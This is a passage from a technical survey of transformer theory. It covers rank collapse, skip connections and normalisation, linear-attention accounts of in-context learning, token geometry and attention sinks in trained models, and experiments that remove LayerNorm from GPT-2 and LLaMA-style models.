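Models with $b = 1.8$ failed at all three skip strengths. These had only 12 layers, so that rank collapse couldn't be the cause.

The diagram's predictions were correct for all six settings, and the models were complete transformers. But the tests at $b = 0.02$ and $b = 1.8$ are too far apart to show whether the boundary lies at 1.41. For finite sequences, Giorlandino and Goldt expect a gradual change that starts at about half that value. The model with a predicted cosine of 0.93 also trained, so a model can learn even when its tokens are very similar at the start.

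One of their results holds at initialisation but no longer applies once training has begun. Below the threshold, the query and key gradients vanish for long sequences even when the tokens differ, yet this is the region where models train. The result requires every pair of tokens to have the same overlap. The first training step breaks this symmetry, because the embeddings receive a gradient through the skip connections and are updated.

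Causal masks also limit the theory. The first few tokens attend to too little of the sequence for the averages to hold, so for GPT-style models the theory approximates only the later tokens.

### Gradient rank in the MLP blocks

Rank collapse can also occur among the features of a single vector. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) studies this in networks of MLP blocks with skip connections and no attention. The main quantity is the effective rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are scaled to sum to one. Random weight matrices and ReLUs reduce this rank, while the skip connection carries the gradient around them.

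How fast a network loses rank depends on the ratio $r$ of the size of the MLP's Jacobian to that of the skip connection's Jacobian, which is the identity. Post-LN keeps $r$ constant by resetting the hidden vector's length at every block. In a Pre-LN network, that length grows like $\sqrt\ell$ with the layer number $\ell$, so $r$ falls like $1/\sqrt\ell$. Without normalisation, $r$ is also constant, because the output of a ReLU MLP without biases scales in proportion to its input. Consistent with this, Everett found that Post-LN and unnormalised networks lost rank at the same rate, while the rank of Pre-LN networks levelled off. A theory that omits normalisation therefore describes rank loss well in Post-LN networks but badly in Pre-LN ones.

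The rank collapse under Post-LN does not seem to happen simply because the derivative of LN removes a direction from the gradient. When Everett blocked the gradient through the vector's length, which stops the derivative from removing that direction but leaves the network's output unchanged, the rank collapsed just as before. The removed directions accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the full rank.

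Expanding the product of Jacobians shows how depth enters. There are $\binom{L}{k}$ paths through exactly $k$ MLPs. At initialisation they point in nearly independent directions, so their combined size relative to the skip path is about

$$\sqrt{\binom{L}{k}}\; r^k \;\approx\; \frac{(r\sqrt L)^k}{\sqrt{k!}},$$

where $r$ is its initial value in the case of Pre-LN. The rank then depends only on $r\sqrt L$, and measurements confirmed this. A network four times as deep needs half the ratio to keep the same rank, which leads to the same $1/\sqrt L$ scaling that Noci and colleagues derived for tokens. Everett points out that this has a cost. If the skip path dominates, the layers act more like an ensemble of shallow networks, and many leading models leave their sublayers unscaled.

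Everett then trained these networks to classify CIFAR-10 images. Post-LN networks whose effective rank had fallen to 1 or 2 percent of the width did little better than chance. Pre-LN networks kept an effective rank of at least 20 percent of the width and trained at every depth and weight scale tested.

In a second experiment on this easy task, low-rank representations, unlike low-rank gradients, were not associated with training failure. ReLU outputs are never negative, so an MLP with a single weight matrix pushes every vector in a similar direction at every block, and different inputs end up with nearly the same representation. A second random matrix prevents this by making the direction differ from block to block. With Pre-LN (using RMSNorm), the two designs reached accuracies within a point of each other at every depth up to 1,000, even though the single-matrix network's representations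 had an effective rank of about two at the start of training.

### What happens to sizes after training

These results all describe random weights. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* analyses weights that minimise the training loss. It proves that minimising the loss alone doesn't limit the sublayer outputs of a Pre-LN network. It also proves that, with weight decay, token size has an upper bound that grows exponentially with depth. For Peri-LN, which also normalises each sublayer's output, the bound grows only linearly.

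The exponential bound is probably far too high for many networks. A Pre-LN sublayer receives a normalised input, so if all the weights stay below a common limit, it can add only a limited amount to each token. Growth is then at most linear here too. How differently the two schemes behave after training depends on how large the weights become.

### Familiar symptoms in a much smaller model

In *Linear Attention Is (Maybe) All You Need (to Understand Transformer Optimization)*, Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023) looked for the simplest model with the training difficulties of real transformers. They chose three layers of linear attention with residual connections and no softmax, MLP or layer normalisation. Each input contains 20 examples $(x_i, y_i)$ of a random linear rule with five-dimensional $x_i$, and the model has to predict $y$ for a new $x$.

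They compared this model with published measurements on five points, and found a similar pattern on each:

| Feature | Measure | Published comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Adam trains faster than SGD | Training loss | Full transformers |
| Gradient noise has heavy tails | Noise at initialisation against the best-fitting Gaussian | Full transformers |
| SGD's path is worse conditioned | Largest curvature of the loss divided by the median | Layers of a full transformer |
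| SGD steps in more sharply curved directions | Curvature along each step | Full transformers |
| Curvature rises with gradient size | Plot of one against the other | An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network |

The resemblance shows that none of these features requires a softmax, LN, an MLP or language data. Under softmax, identical tokens cut off the query and key gradients, as Noci and colleagues describe. This doesn't happen in linear attention, because the weights don't sum to one, yet Adam still beat SGD there. The mechanism therefore can't be the only reason for Adam's advantage, though it may contribute in full models.

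A small model also allows cleaner experiments. Ahn and colleagues replaced the inputs $x_i$ with ones of constant length, which made the gradient noise less heavy-tailed. Both optimisers became faster, but Adam's relative advantage didn't noticeably shrink. They cite a matching result for full transformers, in which Adam kept its advantage even when each step used the whole dataset, which removes gradient noise. Heavy-tailed noise therefore isn't the main cause of Adam's advantage in either case. This is stronger evidence of transfer than the five similarities, because the two models responded alike to a similar change.

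The linear model matches the full transformer much less closely in the size of the effects than in their direction. SGD's condition number was 1.4 to 3.5 times Adam's in the full transformer and 1.6 to 9.6 times in the linear model, depending on the data, and the 9.6 figure had a standard deviation of 13.3. Because the data could be varied so freely, some settings were likely to come close to the published values. Similar behaviour can also have different causes, and a model without LN can't explain why Post-LN needs warm-up. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their findings lack a solid theoretical foundation and that linear regression may not capture what matters about language. They nevertheless claim in a section heading that shallow linear transformers have "the same loss landscape" as practical deep ones, which five qualitative comparisons can't establish.

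### One layer with most of its parts

Proofs about training usually treat attention or the MLP alone. Qin and colleagues write that it "remains insufficiently understood" how far such guarantees extend to the whole architecture. Their convergence proof treats several components together, but only for a single layer with one head and no LN.

The proof gives the skip connection a specific role. Let $Z = \mathrm{Attn}(X) + X$ be the MLP's input at the start of training. The guaranteed rate at which the loss falls depends mainly on

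$$\frac{\sigma_{\min}(Z)^2}{\sigma_{\max}(Z)},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest singular values, taking the worst case over the training sequences. If attention is uniform and there is no skip connection, $Z$ has rank one, the ratio is zero and the guarantee disappears. On a weather dataset, Qin and colleagues measured ratios of about $10^{-13}$ without the skip connection, 0.32 at half strength and 0.56 at full strength, and the models also trained faster in that order.

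The theorem is local, however, because it requires the loss to be already below a limit set by the initial weights. The rate also depends on the smallest singular value of the MLP's hidden activations over the whole training set. For this value to control every possible error, the hidden layer needs at least as many units as the training set has tokens, and language models have billions of times fewer. The measured speed-up supports the explanation of what the skip connection does, but the guarantee doesn't apply to language models.

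### Does in-context learning in language models follow the linear account?

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. The best-known theoretical account says that attention carries out gradient descent on these examples. To fit a linear rule $w$ to examples $(x_i, y_i)$, start at $w = 0$ and take one gradient step on the mean squared error with step size $\eta$ (absorbing a factor of 2). The prediction for a new input $x$ is then

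$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_i\cdot x),$$

which is exactly linear attention with query $x$, keys $x_i$ and values $y_i$.

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) lists what this construction assumes, including attention without softmax and tokens that each hold a complete pair $(x_i, y_i)$. The paper warns against using the construction to explain real in-context learning, because practical transformers violate these assumptions. The regression task is also artificial, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the task removes the meaning of language by design.

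The missing softmax may matter less for long prompts. If the keys are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, the softmax average of infinitely many keys for a query $q$ is exactly $\Sigma q$, which is linear in $q$. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses a limit of this kind to extend a training analysis from linear to softmax attention. But convergence can be slow. When the scores have a standard deviation of 3, the standard deviation of the softmax denominator exceeds its mean until the prompt has about 8,000 tokens. A head that focuses on a few tokens is far from the linear limit.

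The strongest positive result in pretrained models concerns a related claim, that a prompt acts like a change to the weights. Suppose the MLP reads the vector $u$ at some token without the prompt and $u'$ with it. Replacing the MLP's first weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{u^\top (u'-u)\,W}{\|u\|^2}$$

gives $uW' = u'W$, so the changed MLP without the prompt computes what the original computed with it. The added matrix has rank one. *Learning without training* (2025) calls the update implicit, because the model never actually computes it, and adds a vector to account for the skip connection. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the proof to Pre-LN blocks and to any token position. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) applied such updates to Gemma 3 1B and Falcon 7B, and obtained nearly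 identical output probabilities and the same generated text.

This result holds in complete architectures, with normalisation and skip connections included, because it is an algebraic identity. The formula for $W'$ works for any nonzero $u$ and any $u'$, even if the attention weights are random and the model has learned nothing from the prompt. The update depends on $u$, so it changes from token to token, and the paper on Gemma and Falcon states that no single update absorbs the prompt for every query. Gradient descent on the examples would instead produce one rule $w$ for all queries. The experiments therefore confirm that one can rewrite a prompt as a weight change, but they don't show that the change comes from gradient descent.

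The clearest evidence against the linear account is that language models are sensitive to the order of the examples. The sum in the formula for $\hat y$ is the same in any order, and stacking more layers of this kind doesn't change that. *Order Matters* (2025) summarises earlier findings that reordering the examples alone could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, and that the worst orders brought models close to random guessing on some classification tasks. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) found that Llama-3.2-3B was also sensitive to order on a large share of test items. It attributes the effect to position information and the causal mask, which the simple linear model leaves out. A linear model that included them could also depend on order, so these findings count against the order-free version of the account but leave open whether such a model would do better.

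## Token geometry in trained transformers

One can test the predictions about token geometry by running text or images through a trained model and recording the token vectors after each layer. In many trained transformers, these vectors come to point in similar directions. But the token matrix keeps its full rank, similarity falls with depth in some models, and much of the apparent collapse in large language models comes from a single very long vector.

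### Measures that disagree

Researchers mostly use four measures: the tokens' distance from their mean, the average cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens, exact rank and effective rank. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, and is close to 1 when one singular value is much larger than the others. Dovonon and colleagues compute the entropy without squaring the singular values.

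| Tokens | Distance from mean | Average cosine | Exact rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) | 1.41 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (11,10,10), (10,11,10), (10,10,11) | 1.41 | 0.997 | 3 | 1.31 |
| (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,100) | 81.7 | 0 | 3 | 1.12 |

Adding 10 to every coordinate makes the tokens almost parallel but doesn't change the distances between them or the rank. Layer normalisation would remove this particular shared vector because it subtracts each token's mean, whereas RMSNorm would keep it. Making one token 100 times longer leaves every angle at 90° but lowers the effective rank to 1.12, so a low effective rank doesn't imply that the tokens are similar.

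### Similar directions at full rank

The mean-field papers illustrate clustering with one model and one text. In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, Geshkovski and colleagues ran a random Wikipedia paragraph through the 24-layer ALBERT XLarge v2 and plotted histograms of the inner products between pairs of tokens. The share of inner products near 1 grew up to the last layer, and grew further when they ran the model for 48 layers. Rigollet reprints the histograms for layers 0, 5, 30 and 48, the last two of which are beyond the model's normal depth.

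A histogram of pairwise similarities can show more than their average. If the tokens formed $k$ equal, well-separated clusters, about $1/k$ of the pairs would have similarities near 1 and the rest would be lower. A vector shared by all tokens would instead shift the whole histogram to the right. A growing share of pairs near 1 is consistent with clustering, but a large enough shared vector would also produce it.

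Wu and colleagues used more text and more models, running 32 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens through BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT. In all four models the token matrix kept full rank, and its smallest singular value stayed well above zero. The average absolute cosine between tokens rose with depth. In the excerpts for which they plotted all the singular values, one value was usually much larger than the rest, as in the example with the shared 10.

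Absolute cosines are near 1 whether tokens gather at one point or at two opposite points. Some of the theorems with random or general value matrices predict two opposite points, so signed cosines would have made this a better test of the theory.

Dovonon and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, found no single trend across their six models. Even in the four ImageNet classifiers, where tokens became more alike with depth, the effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models. They also reported the change by type of sublayer, with the ImageNet classifiers in the first four rows:

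| Model | Cosine: attention | Cosine: MLP | Cosine: LN | Effective rank: attention | Effective rank: MLP | Effective rank: LN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.06 | −10.2 | −10.3 | +10.4 |
| DeiT-B | +0.19 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −14.3 | −8.8 | +12.4 |
| ViT-L | +0.07 | −0.06 | 0.00 | −18.7 | −17.3 | +17.7 |
| DeiT3-L | +0.21 | +0.12 | −0.17 | −16.9 | −21.1 | +19.2 |
| CIFAR100 model | +0.04 | −0.08 | +0.01 | −0.2 | +5.2 | +0.6 |
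| Small BERT | +0.26 | +0.11 | −0.27 | −5.9 | −6.5 | +6.1 |

Attention raised the average cosine similarity between tokens in all six models, as the theory of averaging would suggest. But MLPs and layer normalisation, which most theorems leave out, had effects of similar size. In the ImageNet models, MLPs lowered the effective rank about as much as attention did, and layer normalisation raised it again. In the CIFAR100 model, the MLPs moved the tokens apart.

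The measures also conflict within a single model. In the small BERT, attention raised the average cosine similarity between tokens but also increased the size of their differences relative to their shared part. This can happen when token vectors have very different lengths, because a few long ones then dominate the differences.

*Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) gives more detailed figures for image models, based on cosines between image patches on the ImageNet validation set. In ViT-B the average was 0.49 after the first block, between 0.21 and 0.25 from the second block to the ninth, and 0.69 after the twelfth. In ViT-L it stayed near 0.2 through much of the middle and reached 0.48 at the end. The equal-angle version of the mean-field model can't reproduce the early fall, because in that model a common cosine that starts above zero can only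 rise. The late rise may be a direct result of training, since it comes just before the classifier, where every patch of an image serves the same label.

The training recipe also matters. In *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, Zhang and Papyan (2026) trained their own ViT-B on ImageNet with the DeiT-3 recipe, and its cosines stayed low at every layer.

### How much a layer mixes tokens

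Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* that a trained layer mixes tokens far less than its attention weights alone suggest. Those weights imply almost complete mixing. They split the output of each attention block (attention, skip connection and LN) into one vector from other tokens and one from the token itself. Their mixing ratio is the length of the vector from other tokens divided by the sum of the two lengths. The table gives its average, in percent, over 992 Wikipedia sequences.

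| What the estimate includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Attention weights and the vectors they multiply | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights and a skip connection of assumed equal strength | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Actual vectors and the actual skip connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| The same, with LN | 18.8 | 16.2 |

The split is exact even with layer normalisation (LN), because LN divides every term in the sum by the same number. That number cancels in the ratio, so the last drop in the ratio comes from LN's mean subtraction and learned scale. Larger models mixed less per layer, with a ratio of 37 percent in BERT-tiny and 15 percent in BERT-large.

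These figures allow a rough correction to the clustering speeds in the mean-field model. With identity matrices and nearly aligned tokens, an ordinary layer has a mixing ratio of about 50 percent and halves the relative differences between tokens. A ratio of 18.8 percent means the attention term is 0.23 times as long as the skip path, so each layer would keep 81 percent of the differences. After BERT-base's 12 layers, about 8 percent would remain, compared with 0.02 percent in the unadjusted model.

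Real value matrices aren't the identity, and Kobayashi and colleagues left out the MLPs, so the 8 percent figure isn't a prediction for BERT. A short vector from other tokens can also carry important information. The measurement shows only that a theorem about attention without its skip connection greatly overstates how much trained layers average their tokens.

### One very long token in large language models

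In recent language models, the clearest sign of collapse appears in the middle layers, where the singular values of the token matrix concentrate on one direction. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced this to the first token. They measured six models with 410 million to about 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 7B, on 7,500 school mathematics problems. Within the first few layers, the length of the first token's vector typically grew by a factor of 1,000 or more. At the same depth, the entropy of the singular values fell and the first token became an attention sink, meaning that many heads put most of their attention on it.

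The link between length and rank is simple mathematics. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token, $R$ the summed squared lengths of the others, and $\alpha$ the average squared cosine between the first token and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. Projecting every token onto the direction of the first one shows that the largest singular value satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R .$$

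If $M$ is much larger than $R$, one direction dominates even when $\alpha = 0$. For example, if 1,000 tokens are at right angles to one another and one is 1,000 times as long as the rest, the average cosine between tokens is zero, but the longest token's direction holds 99.9 percent of the total squared size. The effective rank is 1.01 if the singular values are squared before computing entropy, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do, and 63 if they are not, as in the definition that Dovonon and colleagues use.

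Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause by deleting only what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and no attention sinks formed. In some other models the first token grows in several stages, and they had to delete every stage to remove the effect.

The mean-field model on the sphere can't produce this kind of collapse, since it has no MLP and gives all tokens the same length. The collapse may also matter less than it appears to, because a Pre-LN sublayer takes normalised tokens as input. Normalising the 1,000 tokens in the example would restore their effective rank to 1,000. Measurements of the running sum can therefore suggest that information has been lost when it is still available to the next sublayer.

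Other measurements vary with the model and perhaps with the choice of tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one or two directions explained 50 to 90 percent of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model, it found maximum values of 30 to 40, and explaining the variance took hundreds of directions at every depth. The low maximum in Llama-3-8B seems to contradict the huge first-token vector in that model, unless the analysis excluded that token.

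*ShiftRAG* (2026) reports that covariance between tokens generally rises with depth in Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, while effective rank falls or stays low. The rise in covariance is weak evidence of alignment, because covariance also grows when token vectors get longer, as they tend to under Pre-LN. The trend was stronger in GritLM, a version of Mistral-7B trained for retrieval as well as generation, so further training can change the geometry considerably.

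### Do deep layers stop changing tokens?

A causal mean-field model with identity value matrices predicts that all tokens converge to the first token, which never moves. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports a pattern that looks similar in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. After the layer where the attention sink appears, the sink's normalised vector hardly changes, and the other tokens gradually align with it.

But the mechanism is probably different. In the theorem, the first token attracts the others because attention adds its vector to theirs. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe attention sinks as having value vectors of almost zero length, so a head that attends to one adds almost nothing. A simpler explanation for why the sink stays still is that an update of ordinary size can barely turn a vector 1,000 times longer than usual.

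Deep layers still change the other tokens substantially. *OrthoRank* finds that a token's vector is similar in neighbouring layers, but the changes add up, so its final direction has a low cosine similarity with its direction just after the sink appears.

Consecutive layers don't always move a token in the same direction. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared the updates that neighbouring layers of a Llama model add to the same token. It counts a cosine below −0.1 as a correction, and most corrections lie between −0.15 and −0.25. Chance rarely produces such values, since the cosines between updates to different tokens average −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033. In a continuous-depth model with small steps, consecutive updates should be almost parallel. A smooth flow therefore describes individual layers poorly where these corrections occur, though it might still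 describe the average motion over many layers.

### Why cosines are high

Similar directions can arise without any attraction between tokens. Suppose each token is the sum of a common vector $m$ and an individual part $u_i$, with all these parts at right angles and the individual parts equally long. The cosine between any two tokens is then

$$\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2+\|u\|^2},$$

which is 0.9 when $m$ is three times as long as $u$. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, review several possible origins of such a shared direction, including word frequency, the training objective and attention itself. Their own account emphasises how training amplifies a few directions.

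Part of the shared direction exists before the first attention layer. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) measured the input embeddings of six recent models and found a bias towards common directions, about 60 times stronger in GPT-OSS-120B than in the next most affected model. Attention during inference can't have caused this bias, although it may have influenced the embeddings during training.

Subtracting the mean token seems an obvious way to remove a shared vector. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports cosines both before and after this step. But an average taken afterwards says little. The centred tokens $y_i$ sum to zero, so

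$$\sum_{i\ne j} y_i\cdot y_j = -\sum_i \|y_i\|^2 ,$$

and if they have equal lengths, their average cosine is exactly $-1/(n-1)$, whatever their arrangement. For the 196 patches in Krishna Kumar's images this is −0.005. The measured value in ViT-L was −0.004 in each of the first nine blocks. Krishna Kumar interprets low values like these as a long phase in which representations stay diverse, but two tight clusters of equal size would give the same average. The full distribution of centred cosines would distinguish the two cases.

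A few outlier coordinates can raise the cosine similarity between tokens, just as a shared vector does. If two tokens have 768 independent entries of size about 1, and the same coordinate in both is set to 100, their cosine similarity rises from about 0 to 0.93. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) uses this argument to explain why outlier tokens from different images resemble each other even though they never attended to one another.

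High cosines also occur in models without attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared ten unrelated sentences in the recurrent model Mamba and found an average cosine of 0.9999 between their final states, but only 0.45 between the averages of their token outputs. These vectors represent whole sentences, so they aren't directly comparable with tokens in one text, but they show that a high cosine alone is weak evidence for any particular cause.

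To separate these explanations, one could compare the average similarity of tokens from the same text with that of tokens from unrelated texts at each layer. Tokens attract each other only within a text, while a fixed shared vector or an outlier coordinate raises both averages. This comparison isn't decisive, because tokens in one text also share a topic, and a value matrix with a dominant eigenvector can draw tokens from unrelated texts towards the same line.

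A sharper test is to vary the context length $n$. The mean-field model predicts that tokens merge much faster once $\log n$ exceeds roughly $\beta(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is their typical cosine. There is no reason to expect such a threshold if the similarity comes from a fixed shared vector. One could measure $\beta$ and $\rho$ in a trained head, lengthen the context, and check whether similarity within the text jumps at the predicted length. Most of the measurements described here used short inputs, such as 128-token excerpts or single mathematics problems, so they don't test this prediction.

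Bruno and colleagues describe an intermediate phase in which tokens move towards regions where tokens are denser. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, tested a related idea on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. For each vocabulary item, Quemy averaged the vectors at all positions just before it occurs and followed that average through the layers. In Pythia-160M, 48 percent of the steps between layers went towards higher density, compared with 49 percent when Quemy paired each step with the density around a different item.

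Layers in these models therefore don't push the vocabulary as a whole towards its dense regions. But mean-field theory concerns the tokens of one text, and Quemy points out that attention could still follow an energy within each context. Repeating the experiment with the density of tokens in a single long text would test the theory directly.

### When smoothing helps

Whether growing similarity between tokens does harm depends on the task, though much of the literature treats it as a defect. An image classifier gives one label to the whole image, so its patches can lose many of their differences without harming the classification. A language model has to predict a different next token at most positions, and complete collapse would make that impossible.

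Zhang and Papyan tested this by changing some attention heads to Laplacian heads. An ordinary head with attention matrix $A$ adds $AXH$ to the tokens, where $X$ here stands for the normalised tokens and $H$ is the merged value and output matrix. A Laplacian head instead adds $(I-A)XH$, which depends on the difference between each token and its attention-weighted average. If $H$ reverses the sign, the update moves each token towards that average, so the model can still learn to smooth the tokens.

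In image classifiers, replacing more heads with Laplacian heads generally increased smoothing, with higher cosines in deep layers and less variation within each image. Accuracy on CIFAR100 rose from 75.1 percent with no Laplacian heads to 77.0 percent with all 12. On ImageNet it rose from 81.5 to 82.7 percent with three Laplacian heads per layer, but only to 82.3 percent with 12, so replacing more heads didn't always improve accuracy.

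Replacing all heads also lowered the validation loss of a language model with 1.45 billion parameters from 0.685 to 0.679 bits per byte, and models with 135 and 477 million parameters improved too. Fewer directions captured 99 percent of the variance among tokens in a sequence, while tokens with different continuations became easier to separate. The useful smoothing therefore selectively brought together tokens that share a prediction. The mean-field model with identity matrices cannot do this because it has no training target.

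*Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) adds noise and a trained MLP to a mean-field model. Attention first pulls the tokens towards a cluster, and training then lets them escape from it. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test with cosine similarity alone, since both rising and falling similarity now fit the model. Zhang and Papyan's experiments have a similar weakness, because Laplacian heads change more than the amount of smoothing. The gains show that smoothing is compatible with good performance, but not that it caused the improvement.

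## Removing normalisation or skip connections from working models

Leaving a component out of a theory does little harm if real networks work about as well without it. Researchers have checked this by building working networks that lack layer normalisation (LN) or skip connections. Training a network from scratch without a component shows whether learning depends on it, while removing it from a trained model shows whether the learned computation depends on it. Replacing the component with something simpler shows which of its properties matter, but doesn't produce the network that the theorems describe.

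Trained language models need very little layer normalisation. Skip connections are harder to do without, and most networks that lack them have trained more slowly or performed slightly worse.

### A tanh in place of normalisation

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted LN's outputs against its inputs in three trained networks, for image classification, speech and image generation. In the deeper layers, the points formed an S-shaped curve resembling the hyperbolic tangent. LN divides every entry of a token by the same number, so the points from a single token lie on a straight line. The line is flatter for tokens with a larger standard deviation, and together the lines form the curve. About 99 percent of the points lay in the curve's nearly straight middle part. The rest were extreme values from a few coordinates, which LN had squashed.

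Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced every normalisation layer with

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + b ,$$

where $\alpha$ is one learned number per layer. The function acts on each entry separately and computes no mean or standard deviation. They trained both versions of each model from scratch.

| Model | Measure | With normalisation | With tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, images | Accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% |
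| ViT-L, images | Accuracy | 83.1% | 83.6% |
| DiT-XL, image generation | FID (lower is better) | 19.9 | 20.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, speech | Validation loss | 1.92 | 1.91 |
| LLaMA 7B, language | Training loss | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| LLaMA 70B, language | Training loss | 1.45 | 1.45 |

At all four LLaMA sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, the two versions had the same average score on 15 language tasks to three decimal places. The language models needed an extra learned scale after the embedding and different starting values for $\alpha$. Each model was trained on 200 billion tokens, fewer than three per parameter for the largest, so the results don't show how the two versions would compare after much longer training.

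These networks still contain a squashing function, so they aren't the norm-free models that the theorems describe. They also differ from models with LN in how they treat a token's scale. RMSNorm gives the tokens $(1,2)$ and $(10,20)$ the same output, but tanh with $\alpha = 0.5$ turns them into $(0.46, 0.76)$ and $(1.00, 1.00)$. So the tokens in these networks don't lie on a sphere, and the mean-field model on the sphere doesn't describe them.

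Results about what a network can compute carry over more easily to tanh than to LN. On a bounded set, $\tanh(\alpha x)/\alpha$ approaches $x$ as $\alpha$ shrinks, so Yun and colleagues' approximation theorem holds with tanh layers without any extra coordinates. The slope of $\tanh(\alpha x)$ never exceeds $\alpha$, so Hahn's bound on the influence of one symbol applies to tanh networks with fixed weights, but not to networks that use LN with $\varepsilon = 0$.

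### Taking layer normalisation out of GPT-2

Zhu and colleagues suspect that normalisation matters because it squashes extreme values. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the squashing altogether from four finished GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each token's standard deviation with a fixed average $\bar\sigma$:

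$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma} + b .$$

Once normalisation uses a fixed divisor, it can be merged into the next weight matrix. The resulting model has only attention, MLPs and skip connections, like the one in Yun and colleagues' theorem.

Replacing every LN at once damaged the models beyond repair. Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned after each replacement, for a total of 300 steps with the smallest model and 800 with the largest. They added a loss term that penalised tokens whose standard deviation differed from the average. Like the padding in Ni and colleagues' proofs, this term is meant to keep LN's divisor nearly constant, but it trains the model to do so within its existing width instead of adding coordinates.

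Removing layer normalisation raised the loss on held-out web text by 0.067 for the smallest model and by 0.014 to 0.025 for the other three, compared with models that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned for equally long with layer normalisation in place. A rise of 0.025 corresponds to 2.6 percent higher perplexity. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap.

The largest model also failed on rare inputs. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, its mean loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original model, although the median losses were 1.09 and 1.01. A very small number of sequences caused the difference, which almost disappeared when Baroni and colleagues left out sequences with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data, such as certain control characters. They conclude that LN "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". This conclusion is reasonable for GPT-2 on ordinary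 text, but the failures suggest that squashing still protects a model from unusual inputs.

### Effects on interpretability

Layer normalisation (LN) complicates explaining a model's output, because it divides each component's output by a number that depends on all the components. Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component, such as an attention head, adds to the score of the next token, and it treats that divisor as fixed. Baroni and colleagues found that, in the original GPT-2 Small, the estimates for attention heads were off by 49 percent of the average true effect. The error was necessarily zero in the model without LN, because its final step is linear.

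Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal vector with the corresponding vector from another prompt. Its errors were about the same size without LN, which researchers had suspected of causing them, so other nonlinear parts of the network are probably responsible.

Removing LN also kept the first token's vector short. In GPT-2 Medium, its length grew from about 500 to 3,600 with LN but stayed between 300 and 500 without it. The extra loss term encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without that term. The share of heads that put at least 30 percent of their attention on the first token fell only from 55 to 45 percent, so most of the attention sinks in GPT-2 evidently don't need such a long vector. In Llama 3 8B, by contrast, deleting the update that made the first token's vector long also removed the sinks.

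The models without LN were also overconfident. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP lengthen the final token vector without favouring any particular word. The final LN then shrinks everything else in the vector, which makes the prediction less certain. This can't happen when the divisor is fixed, and disabling the three strongest of these neurons no longer affected GPT-2 Medium's loss. Baroni and colleagues think the missing effect of these neurons explains only part of the overconfidence.

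### Fading normalisation out during training

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, remove normalisation gradually from many layers at once. For RMSNorm with divisor $r(x)$, their layer computes

$$g\,\frac{x}{r(x)}\odot\gamma \;+\; (1-g)\,c\,x\odot\tilde\gamma .$$

The gate $g$ starts at 1, which gives ordinary RMSNorm, and later falls smoothly to 0. Just before the fall begins, the constant $c$ is set so that the two terms match as closely as possible on average. The same gate controls every normalisation layer being removed.

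The table compares losses on web text after fine-tuning GPT-2. The last two columns use an LN version of the gate.

| GPT-2 model | LN kept | Removed one at a time (Baroni and colleagues) | Faded out, final LN kept | All faded out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
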